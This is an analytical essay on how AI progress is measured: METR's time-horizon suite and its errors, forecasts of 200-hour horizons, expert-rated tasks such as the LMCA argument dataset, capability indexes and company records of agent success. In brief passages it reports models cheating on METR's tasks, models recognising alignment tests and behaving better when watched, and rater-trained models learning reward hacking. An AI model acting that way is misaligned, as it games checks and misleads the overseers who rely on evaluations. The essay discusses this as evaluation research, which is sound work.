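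The lengths of those tasks are now the weaker part of the measurement. If METR's estimates for TH2 have the same random errors as its earlier ones, the three baselines could reveal a shared error in the estimates only if it was larger than a factor of about 3.4, even if the baseline times were exactly right. A twofold error could easily go unnoticed, and would make a model measured on the new tasks look better or worse by one doubling, or 3.6 months of progress at the current pace.

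This kind of error could also distort the trend. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is robust holds only if errors affect every task length alike. Errors confined to the new long tasks would mainly change the newest models' time horizons, and therefore the slope of the most recent part of the chart.

The plots that Nguyen and Fithian recommend would show whether the new tasks were much easier for AIs than expected from their lengths, but not why. METR might have overestimated how long the tasks take people, or the extra hours might add little difficulty for AIs. Only more human baselines would distinguish these explanations.

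### When time horizons would reach 200 hours

According to accounts of the post, METR's naive extrapolation has time horizons reaching 200 hours in July 2027. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes log₂(200/40), or about 2.3, doublings. At 3.6 months each, they would take 8.4 months, so a count starting on 20 November 2026 also gives a date around the end of July 2027. With the fastest and slowest doubling times in METR's interval, the date would be mid-April or the beginning of November, respectively.

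Starting from Mythos Preview gives a similar answer. Going from 16 hours to 200 takes 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, which suggests a date of May 2027. This calculation treats METR's estimate of at least 16 hours as exactly 16.

The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that the pace will stay the same and that 200-hour tasks will follow the same pattern as shorter ones. METR's January note says there is a good argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since an AI as generally capable as a person would have no upper limit on its time horizon. But it warns that the pool of tasks METR draws from isn't very well defined, and that reasonable ways of extending it could produce quite different trends.

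If the extrapolation is right, the new suite will need replacing before July. METR stopped trusting estimates from the previous suite at 16 hours, about half the length of its longest task. The equivalent limit for a 200-hour task is 100 hours, and time horizons would grow from 40 hours to 100 in less than five months, by about April 2027. One 200-hour human attempt takes five weeks, during which time horizons grow by about a quarter. METR would have to start building and timing the next tasks almost as soon as it had published these.

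METR's original paper extrapolated that models would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in about 2030. At the November pace, a model with a 40-hour time horizon would get there sooner, in early July 2027.

### Lower success on costlier tasks

Two tasks that take a person the same time may cost very different amounts to run. According to accounts of METR's November post, models succeed less often on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones of equal length. If the cost includes computing power for experiments, one likely reason is that an agent can repeat a cheap test hundreds of times but may get only one or two chances at an expensive training run. AI companies can also give their models far more practice on tasks that are cheap to attempt.

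Cost could bias a suite's results because evaluators have reasons to choose cheap tasks. If one run of a task used $10,000 of computing power, METR's six runs would cost $60,000 for each model, and 20 such tasks would cost $1.2 million. METR's January note lists ease of running among the things task designers have to trade against realism. A suite of mostly cheap tasks would overstate time horizons for expensive research.

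OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The January note mentions this result, but its author still didn't know the reason for it.

OpenAI's report on its own research gives some idea of how agents do outside a test suite. The company estimates how often agents complete tasks by themselves and how long those tasks would take a person:

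| Estimated human time | Agents' success in March 2026 | Agents' success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the two October figures, using the geometric midpoint of each range, reaches 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes. The March figures give about 50 minutes. These estimates are rough because each curve has only two points, but they imply a doubling time of about five months, slightly longer than the upper end of METR's interval.

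The October figure is about an eighteenth of a working week. Part of that gap may come from whose time the two organisations use. METR's task lengths are for newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates are presumably for its own staff. In METR's small comparison, newcomers took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. A job that takes OpenAI's staff two hours might therefore take a newcomer ten to 36 hours, so the two results could be closer than they look.

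At an 80% success rate, the gap seems too large for this explanation alone. Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate time horizons for real work. Faisal reports the results as about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. (The two-point October curve also reaches 80% at about 16 minutes.) Differences in human time might explain a factor of 18 at most, so something else about the work must make it harder for agents.

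The kind of work probably has a large effect on how often agents succeed. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. In October, their success rate was only 11 percentage points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks. Some of the difference between kinds of work may come from task length, but a suite of longer tasks that were mainly of one kind could give a badly misleading time horizon for the others.

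### Comparing the cost of progress

METR has also tried a design that doesn't fix a task's length. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement on an open-ended problem. The AI achieves more with smaller budgets, and the person achieves more with larger ones.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about how long their improvements took, and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour, so each 1% gain would cost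 about $2,500.

If each 1% gain in speed had taken 16 hours, the volunteers' 33-fold speedup would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years for one person. The early gains were probably much easier, so the real total may be far lower. But METR can use the contest as a record of a long project without having to pay anyone to repeat it.

METR had six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, the price of 22 hours of human work at METR's hourly rate. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but careful checking showed their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. The Decoder expects that newer models could change these results.

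The result of a run shows how much progress a model made and what the run cost, including computing power, rather than only whether the model passed. A model can't reach a ceiling as long as further improvement is possible. But the contest is a single project in one narrow field, and it doesn't meet METR's criterion for a long task because many volunteers worked on it in separate steps.

The time the work took people is also very uncertain, as METR stresses. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An expert who estimates a task's length from a finished solution could easily leave out those hours, and the estimated lengths in TH2 could be too short for the same reason.

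METR also wanted to know whether the models' ideas were good, which the training time alone couldn't show. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

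## Scoring work that has no automatic check

A 200-hour task gives a strong model more chances to fail than a 30-hour one, but it may still be unlike the work people do in 200 hours. In one of METR's eight-hour tasks, the agent has to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. The agent knows this goal from the start, and the result can be timed automatically. An employee of a trading firm might first have to find out whether speed was the problem, and later persuade colleagues to use the faster version.

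Lee points out that real workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, the goal may change, and people may disagree about whether the work was done well. Lee expects these complications to matter more as tasks lengthen to weeks or months. They are also hard to measure, partly because employers struggle to judge human workers in the same situations.

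### Witkin's argument from realism

METR's original paper listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real work, which Witkin quotes:

- A program scores every task. This restricts the form an answer can take, and tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements.
- The agent never has to work with, or compete against, other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
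- Few tasks punish a single mistake, partly because METR wanted to keep down the cost of human baselines.
- Little changes in the agent's surroundings unless the agent changes it.

METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and used them to score every task that takes a person a minute or more. On the messier half of those tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin says this should arguably have been METR's main result, since METR itself saw messiness as part of the difference between its tasks and hard real ones.

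The strongest version of the argument is that METR could include only tasks that a program could score, which excluded much of the ambiguity that makes real work hard. Naam likewise says that mechanical scoring biases AI benchmarks in general towards "cut and dry" tasks. If models improve faster on such tasks, time horizons can keep doubling at the same rate while models get only slightly better at the rest of a job. Adding longer tasks scored the same way wouldn't fix this.

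The argument is stronger than the 30% figure used to support it. The figure comes from March 2025, when the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. The messier tasks were probably also longer on average, which would lower success rates even if messiness made no difference. But the figure could understate the problem, because a program scored the messy tasks too, so those tasks don't measure how well models do when success is a matter of judgement.

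When METR announced the measure, it wrote that models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how their measured progress corresponded to real-world impact.

### When maintainers review code that passes the tests

METR has compared automatic scoring with human review on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. An agent succeeds if its proposed change to the code passes a set of tests. According to METR's *Notes*, METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the test-passing changes written by recent agents. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, break something the tests don't cover or ignore the project's conventions.

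Rejecting half of the passing work can do much more than halve a time horizon. Take the illustrative model from earlier sections, with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and β = 0.69, and suppose that reviewers accept the same share, a, of its passing work at every task length. For its work to pass both the tests and the review half the time, it has to pass the tests at a rate of 0.5/a. On this curve, that happens at a task length of

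16 × (2a − 1) hours

| Share of passing work that reviewers accept | 50% time horizon after review |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16 hours |
| 90% | 12.8 hours |
| 75% | 8 hours |
| 60% | 3.2 hours |
| 50% | none |

If reviewers accept only half of the work that passes every test, the model has no time horizon, because its success rate is at most 50% even on very short tasks. In practice, reviewers would probably accept a larger share of short changes than long ones, so the real effect would depend on the mix of short and long changes.

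METR says that a naive reading of benchmark scores may overestimate how useful agents are "without more elicitation or human feedback". Maintainers also send back plenty of code written by people, who then revise it. An agent might be able to fix many of its rejected changes after a round of comments too. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same number of attempts and report how often reviewers accepted each group's code.

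METR's suite already depends partly on human judgement, because its staff decide which passes were cheating. This mattered most for GPT-5.6 Sol, where METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

### The judgement-heavy tasks of November 2026

In their November post, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on tasks that call for judgement as well as on the longer software tasks, because much of AI research consists of deciding what is worth doing.

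In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In its announcement on X, METR called some of the designs "borderline-useful".

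These accounts are compatible if METR's raters had a middle category between useful and not useful. Most likely, some designs reached that category and none was clearly useful. If so, a yes-or-no count with borderline designs recorded as failures would not show a year of progress.

A result of zero is also weaker evidence when the raters saw fewer designs. If a model produces a useful design one time in ten, it has a 35% chance of producing none in ten attempts, but only a 4% chance of producing none in 30.

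Evaluation design is a good test of judgement because a program can check that an evaluation runs, but can't check that it measures anything worth knowing. In a note published four days before the November post, METR researchers described one fault a designer would have to avoid. They had AI agents investigate 19 evaluations of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than usual, so an evaluation that runs perfectly could still produce a misleading result.

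In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset. The task was one of five that METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September, during ten working days of testing before the model's release.

### How experts rated philosophical arguments

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built LMCA to test reasoning about questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by debating arguments (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2026). For example, nobody can mark a model right or wrong for saying that utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a particular objection to it is strong or misses the point.

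Each item in the dataset pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of that text. Human experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Centrality is how important the attacked point is to the position, and strength is how well the attack succeeds. The other scales are correctness, clarity, "dead weight" (how much of the critique is beside the point), whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and overall quality. A model then rates the same critiques, and a program compares the model's ratings with the experts'.

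One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique, that the first premise already contains an "ought", is mistaken because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that her moral beliefs are true. Three experts gave the mistaken critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, and rated a critique of the second premise between 0.95 and 1.

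Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the mistaken critique 0.9. How much this error matters depends on the weight given to each scale. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses LMCA to test smaller models, gives the weights. The table applies them to Opus 4's ratings, with Emery Cooper's ratings as the reference.

| Scale | Weight | Cooper's rating | Opus 4's rating | Added to the error |
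|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | | | **0.73** |

This was one of Opus 4's largest mistakes. Opus 4's average error across the dataset was 0.24, and GPT-5 had the lowest, at 0.21. If the human rater finds a critique very unclear, only overall quality and clarity count, because the rater can't reliably judge its other qualities without understanding it.

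Only the product of centrality and strength counts, because raters draw the line between the two differently. Four experts rated a critique of approval voting, a system in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. They agreed fairly well on its overall quality, with ratings from 0.27 to 0.35, but much less on its strength (0.55 to 0.94) and centrality (0.33 to 0.50).

Cooper and colleagues also used a simpler measure, which checks whether a model ranks pairs of critiques in the same order as Cooper and penalises mistakes more when Cooper saw a large difference between the two. Random ratings had an error of 0.173. GPT-5, the best model in 2025, had an error of 0.080, a little less than half as much.

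### How expert scoring goes wrong

Cooper and colleagues hid the source of all but some early critiques from the raters. A rater who knows the source and expects models to reason badly might mark down their work. But the raters could often tell from the style that a language model had written a critique. An evaluator could have someone rewrite all the critiques in one style, but this costs more and may remove some of the faults the raters are supposed to find.

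A model can also use style to score well without good judgement. In LMCA, critiques written by models were disproportionately weak and long critiques by the research team were almost always strong, so a model could do well by recognising who wrote each one. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* uses 763 critiques, all written by people, which removes the most obvious clue.

Having two or more raters shows how far a result depends on one person's opinion, but the raw rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two METR researchers each call 10% of evaluation designs useful. Even if they chose at random, they would agree on 82% of the designs, mostly because both would say no. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters fill:

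κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two researchers agree 85% of the time, κ is (0.85 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.17. They would then agree only slightly more often than chance would predict for two people who usually say no.

When the LMCA raters disagreed sharply, they discussed the item. Anyone who had overlooked something could add a new rating, but the original stayed on record. Keeping the original matters because discussion can produce agreement simply because raters defer to a more confident colleague. Cooper gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and the other five raters gave 512. Nearly half of the 951 critiques must therefore have been rated only by Cooper.

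Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest AI raters. This takes little effort and can catch slips, but it can't catch a mistake that Cooper and the models share. It probably makes the models look slightly better than they are, since the corrections mostly bring her reference ratings closer to theirs.

Raters' mistakes also limit how high a model can score on a judged test. If an expert ranks one in ten pairs of arguments the wrong way round, a model that ranks every pair correctly scores 90%, and it would have to copy the expert's mistakes to score 100%. MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, has a similar limit. Lee notes that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly.

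This is becoming a practical problem for test builders. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, says test builders went from relying on undergraduates to PhD students and then to leading experts. He says even these experts are "sometimes ever so slightly wrong", and models have begun to catch their mistakes. Experts can check their judgment of a program by running it, but they can check their answer to a philosophical question only against another expert's.

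Technical settings can spoil a judged test as easily as an automatic one. When *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* limited each response to 1,024 tokens, most answers from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models it tested, broke off mid-reasoning. The paper had to rerun that model with four times the limit, and the rerun covered fewer than half of the critiques.

### What the ratings cost

Rating a short LMCA item takes about 5 to 15 minutes. At that pace, all 1,458 ratings would take 120 to 365 hours, and more if many of the items were long. At METR's reported rates of $200 to $350 an hour, the ratings would cost $24,000 to $128,000, comparable to one or two human attempts at a 200-hour task.

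This money pays for a test that evaluators can reuse on any number of models, because the experts rate the critiques only once. But the test measures how well a model judges existing arguments. To test how well models produce something new, as in METR's evaluation-design task, evaluators need new ratings for every model.

Suppose a model writes 30 evaluation designs, and two experts each spend two hours rating every design. The ratings take 120 hours and cost $24,000 to $42,000 per model. The evaluator also needs designs by people for comparison, and should mix them in so that the raters don't know which are which. If each takes an expert 20 hours to write, 30 of them cost another $120,000 to $210,000. The evaluator can reuse them for other models, though the raters may start to recognise them.

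Expert scoring would be very expensive for a whole task suite. Six runs of 228 tasks produce 1,368 results, so at half an hour each, one expert would need 684 hours, or about 17 weeks of full-time work, to score a single model. METR could reduce this by having people review only a random sample of the passes and estimating from it what share of the rest they would accept.

### Why practice on checkable tasks may widen the gap

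Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and in coding and mathematics a program can do this millions of times. As Newsroom America's summary notes, the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Models may therefore improve fastest on the kind of task that METR's suite can measure. If their time horizons doubled every four months on work a program can check and every eight months on work that requires judgment, the ratio between the two would grow almost threefold in a year and eightfold in two.

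Cooper and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this. They compared ten pairs of models, or settings of the same model, in which one used "thinking" and the other didn't. A model that uses thinking reasons at length before it answers. Thinking reduced the error in ranking arguments in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The changes were mostly within the margin of error. Their best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophical questions.

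The same results show that judgement improves along with other abilities. Newer and larger models generally rated arguments better than older and smaller ones from the same company. GPT-5 and o3-pro, both heavily trained on checkable problems, had the lowest ranking errors. Opus 5.5's progress on evaluation design is more recent evidence of improvement. The gap could therefore widen even while models get better at both kinds of work.

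Companies could also train models directly on ratings from experts, or from another model in their place. This would give them a score to train on where none existed before. But the trained model may learn to write what the rater likes, whether or not the work is good, which is a form of reward hacking.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. According to Newsroom America, he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

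### What a time horizon can mean for judged work

METR could still calculate a time horizon for work that only people can score. It would time experts on the tasks, have a panel rate the experts' results and the model's without knowing whose was whose, and choose a pass mark. The time horizon would be the task length at which the panel accepts half of the model's work. A stricter panel could give the same model a much shorter time horizon, so the result would mean little without the rubric, the pass mark and the rate at which the panel accepted the experts' own work. METR also could not simply put the result on the same chart as the time horizons for software.

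Length also may not be a good guide to difficulty in this kind of work. In November, models could finish software tasks that take people a working week, but they were still worse than people at rating short philosophical critiques, which takes people only minutes. This doesn't mean their time horizon for philosophy is ten minutes, because a model can do worse than people without failing half the time. But if models can be weak at ten-minute judgements and strong at 40-hour programming tasks, a research manager can't use the 40-hour figure to decide whether to trust a model's choice of what to program.

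Progress is harder still to express in hours. The change from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" shows improvement but doesn't give a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart the two levels are. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November post, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Raters' standards can also drift, and a design that impressed them in 2025 may look ordinary a year later. METR would have to mix old designs in with the new ones and have the panel rate them all again to separate that drift from real progress.

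## Estimating capability without longer tasks

Longer tasks and expert ratings are slow and expensive to get, and other evidence is often available sooner. By the time METR published its result for Mythos Preview in May, Anthropic had combined the model's scores on many other tests into a single number, and a blogger had converted that number into hours.

### How a capability index works

Anthropic's number is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and places models and benchmarks on one scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula for a model's score on a benchmark:

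score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model two units above the benchmark scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

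Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit all its results, which cover about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. Most models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks, but the overlaps put them all on one scale. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one. With α = 1 for both, the new benchmark is two units harder. Model B has taken only the new benchmark and scores 88%, so it is four units above A. On the old benchmark it would score about 98%, too close to the ceiling to tell it apart from an even stronger model. The index can keep rising as long as people keep making harder benchmarks and some models take both the old ones and the new.

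METR's formula for time horizons has almost the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the capability and the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, whereas Epoch estimates it from AI results and needs no human baselines. An index can therefore show whether a model is ahead of its predecessors across many kinds of test, even when METR's suite doesn't have long enough tasks.

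Index points do not measure time, however, and their size is set by convention. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the scale. Companies also calculate their own versions of the index from different tests. Anthropic's version (AECI) includes internal benchmarks. OpenAI's rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch's index since late 2024. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* warns that these two indexes use different mixes of benchmarks, so the figures are not directly comparable.

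### Converting points into hours

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives a rule of thumb for turning ECI points into time horizons. Among the models METR had tested, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon:

new 80% time horizon = old 80% time horizon × 2^(points gained/5)

Mythos Preview offers a test of the rule. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads scores of about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's chart. On a later version of the chart, the scores look closer to 152 and 159. Under the rule, a gap of seven or eight points means 1.4 to 1.6 doublings. Since Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon is 1 hour 10 minutes, Mythos Preview's should be between 3 hours 5 minutes and 3 hours 32 minutes. METR measured it at 3 hours 6 minutes. The match is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the scores come from Anthropic's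 index, while the rule is for Epoch's.

Conversions to a 50% time horizon vary much more. The same blog post put Mythos Preview at 87 hours, well above METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It started from Anthropic's own trend lines. With a bend in the line at Opus 4.6, growth went from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. The post assumed that the 50% time horizon had been doubling every three months and would speed up by the same factor. Two months separated the release of Opus 4.6 from the announcement of Mythos Preview, so

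3 months / 4.28 ≈ 0.7 months per doubling

2 months / 0.7 ≈ 2.86 doublings

12 hours × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

Other assumptions, all of them defensible, give very different answers from the same starting point:

| Assumption about the two months | Doublings | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No speedup, one doubling every three months | 0.67 | 19 hours |
| Speedup of 1.86 times (bend in the line at Opus 4.5) | 1.24 | 28 hours |
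| Gain of eight points, at five points per doubling | 1.6 | 36 hours |
| Gain of eight points, worth six months of earlier progress | 2.04 | 49 hours |
| Speedup of 4.28 times (bend in the line at Opus 4.6) | 2.86 | 87 hours |

The last row's rate of 67.4 points a year implies a gain of about 11 points in two months, but the gain read from the chart in the post is seven or eight. The post's author noticed the mismatch and wondered whether the reading was off. The steep part of a line that bends at Opus 4.6 is also probably based on little more than Mythos Preview itself.

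Every row treats Opus 4.6's time horizon as exactly 12 hours. METR's interval for that model is 5 to 66 hours, and using those values in the last row gives a range of 36 to 480 hours. The conversions also depend on the choice of index. Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that Epoch had not released an official score for Mythos Preview and that outsiders believed the model was on trend on the public index. If they are right, the first row may be the most accurate.

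The post also included some direct evidence for a long time horizon. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. But two successes in three tasks are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

By November, METR estimated from its longer tasks that the best models could complete work that takes about a working week. The 87-hour estimate therefore looks much too high for a model announced in April, although the two figures are based on different tasks. In a later conversion reported by Naam, Todd used AECI to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is close to METR's November result. An index conversion may therefore be useful for filling in a trend, but the choice of trend can change the estimate by a factor of four or five.

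### Whether the units are equal

A bend in the line shows faster progress only if a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Degrees Celsius have this property, since going from 1°C to 2°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 21°C. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has it. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better.

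The logistic curve sets the size of the units on Epoch's index. Epoch assumes that, apart from differences in slope, the same two scores represent the same gap in capability on every benchmark. Other S-shaped curves can fit the data just as well and would space the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the spacing hardly affects the broad picture. Replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives a similar-looking chart.

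A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks around tasks that current models do poorly on. Growth in ECI sped up in 2024, at about the time reasoning models arrived, but many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared then. Lewis finds that the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Part of the acceleration could therefore come from a change in what the index measures.

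Time horizons began growing faster at about the same point, and Lewis suspects a similar cause. The best models were then moving from the single-step tasks in METR's suite to the longer HCAST tasks, where a small gain in ability has a bigger effect on success. If a model's success rate on one step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%. The move to longer tasks would therefore make steady improvement look like acceleration. Lewis admits the evidence is far from conclusive. But if Lewis is right, the agreement between ECI and time horizons does little to confirm that progress sped up in 2024, because both measures could share the same distortion.

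Measuring in hours doesn't solve the problem. METR's 50% time horizons are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this step would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. If it were proportional to the logarithm, the step would be an ordinary 1.3 doublings. Lewis leans towards the logarithm, because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially as it gets harder. A gifted mathematician may finish a problem a thousand times faster than a novice without being a thousand times better at mathematics in any ordinary sense.

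This argument implies that claims like "progress has doubled in speed" are incomplete without a unit of progress. It does not affect rankings, or a time horizon read literally as hours of human work on a particular suite. Lewis suggests that money may be the least bad unit, and METR's expenditure horizon is one attempt to use it.

### Records of real work

An AI company can also study records of how its staff use agents in their ordinary work. The staff have already chosen the tasks, so nobody has to design them. The records can show whether agents finish the jobs people give them, in unfamiliar code and with incomplete instructions, which a suite of self-contained tasks can't show however long the tasks are.

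The most detailed records come from OpenAI. In its November figures, its agents' unaided success rate doubled between March and October 2026, to 46%, on research tasks lasting two to four hours, and nearly tripled, to 35%, on those lasting four to eight. Both the outcomes and the task lengths are estimates. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI said it used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines records of researchers' sessions and judges whether the work succeeded, and grouped tasks by how long it estimated a person would take. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November figures use an updated method, according to Naam, so the two sets can't be read as one trend.

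Leaving out uncertain outcomes can make the estimated success rate quite inaccurate. If 30% of sessions were uncertain and 46% of the others succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The success rate among the uncertain sessions might also change over time, for instance if agents got better at producing work that looks finished.

OpenAI also warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of job: monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and writing code for the systems that serve models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the jobs to half, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52%,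 even though the agents are no better at either job.

The bias could also go the other way. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder jobs of the same length, and the success rate would then understate the improvement. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work, which makes an understatement plausible. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

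OpenAI could remove some of the confusion by recalculating October's success rate with March's mix of jobs, but that would not account for jobs becoming harder within each category. Running old and new models on the same sample of past jobs would solve this problem. However, the sample would be a fixed task suite, and strong models would eventually reach its ceiling too.

Company records also contain evidence about where ideas come from, which pass rates don't measure. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae reports, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. These accounts depend on memory and on how generously people share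 credit, but they bear directly on whether models are starting to contribute ideas as well as labour.

### Why real-work time horizons are so much shorter

Naam divided the 80% time horizons estimated from ECI by those implied by company records, which gave ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google DeepMind. The company records implied horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google DeepMind, so the ECI estimates must have been about nine hours and six hours.

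Some of this gap arises because METR measures how long newcomers take, while the companies presumably have their own staff in mind. In METR's small comparison, newcomers took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. Dividing Naam's ratios by that range still leaves a gap of about two to eight times.

The amount of help matters too. OpenAI's figures count what agents did unaided, but its researchers often step in. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one answer from a colleague can be very useful, but it doesn't count as succeeding alone. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, so the same agent might not need to ask.

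Using an 80% success rate probably also widens the gap, because when jobs of the same length vary in difficulty, the 80% point falls to very short tasks. At 50%, the rough curve through OpenAI's October figures gave a task length of about 1/18 of a working week, so the gap is roughly half as large as at 80%.

Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools, so those problems are unlikely to explain much more of the 33-fold gap unless the allowance was too small. Errors in the index conversion could explain some of it, because under the five-point rule an index score five points too high doubles the estimated time horizon.

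Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more than the gap's size, because a constant gap would only delay a forecast by a fixed number of doublings. It is also the claim most vulnerable to changes in the work researchers delegate. If they gave agents harder work each month, the real-work time horizon would rise slowly even while the agents improved quickly.

Neither the 33 nor the 41 is very reliable as an exact ratio, but the plausible corrections don't remove the gap at 80%. Someone deciding whether to let an agent do a day's work unsupervised should give the company records more weight than an index conversion.

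### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

People outside an AI company often can't test the strongest models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Evaluators can use this kind of assessment to study how fast unreleased models are improving and why. With a task suite, they would need access to the models to measure the rate of improvement, and even then they couldn't determine its cause.

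METR published its findings on 5 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff.

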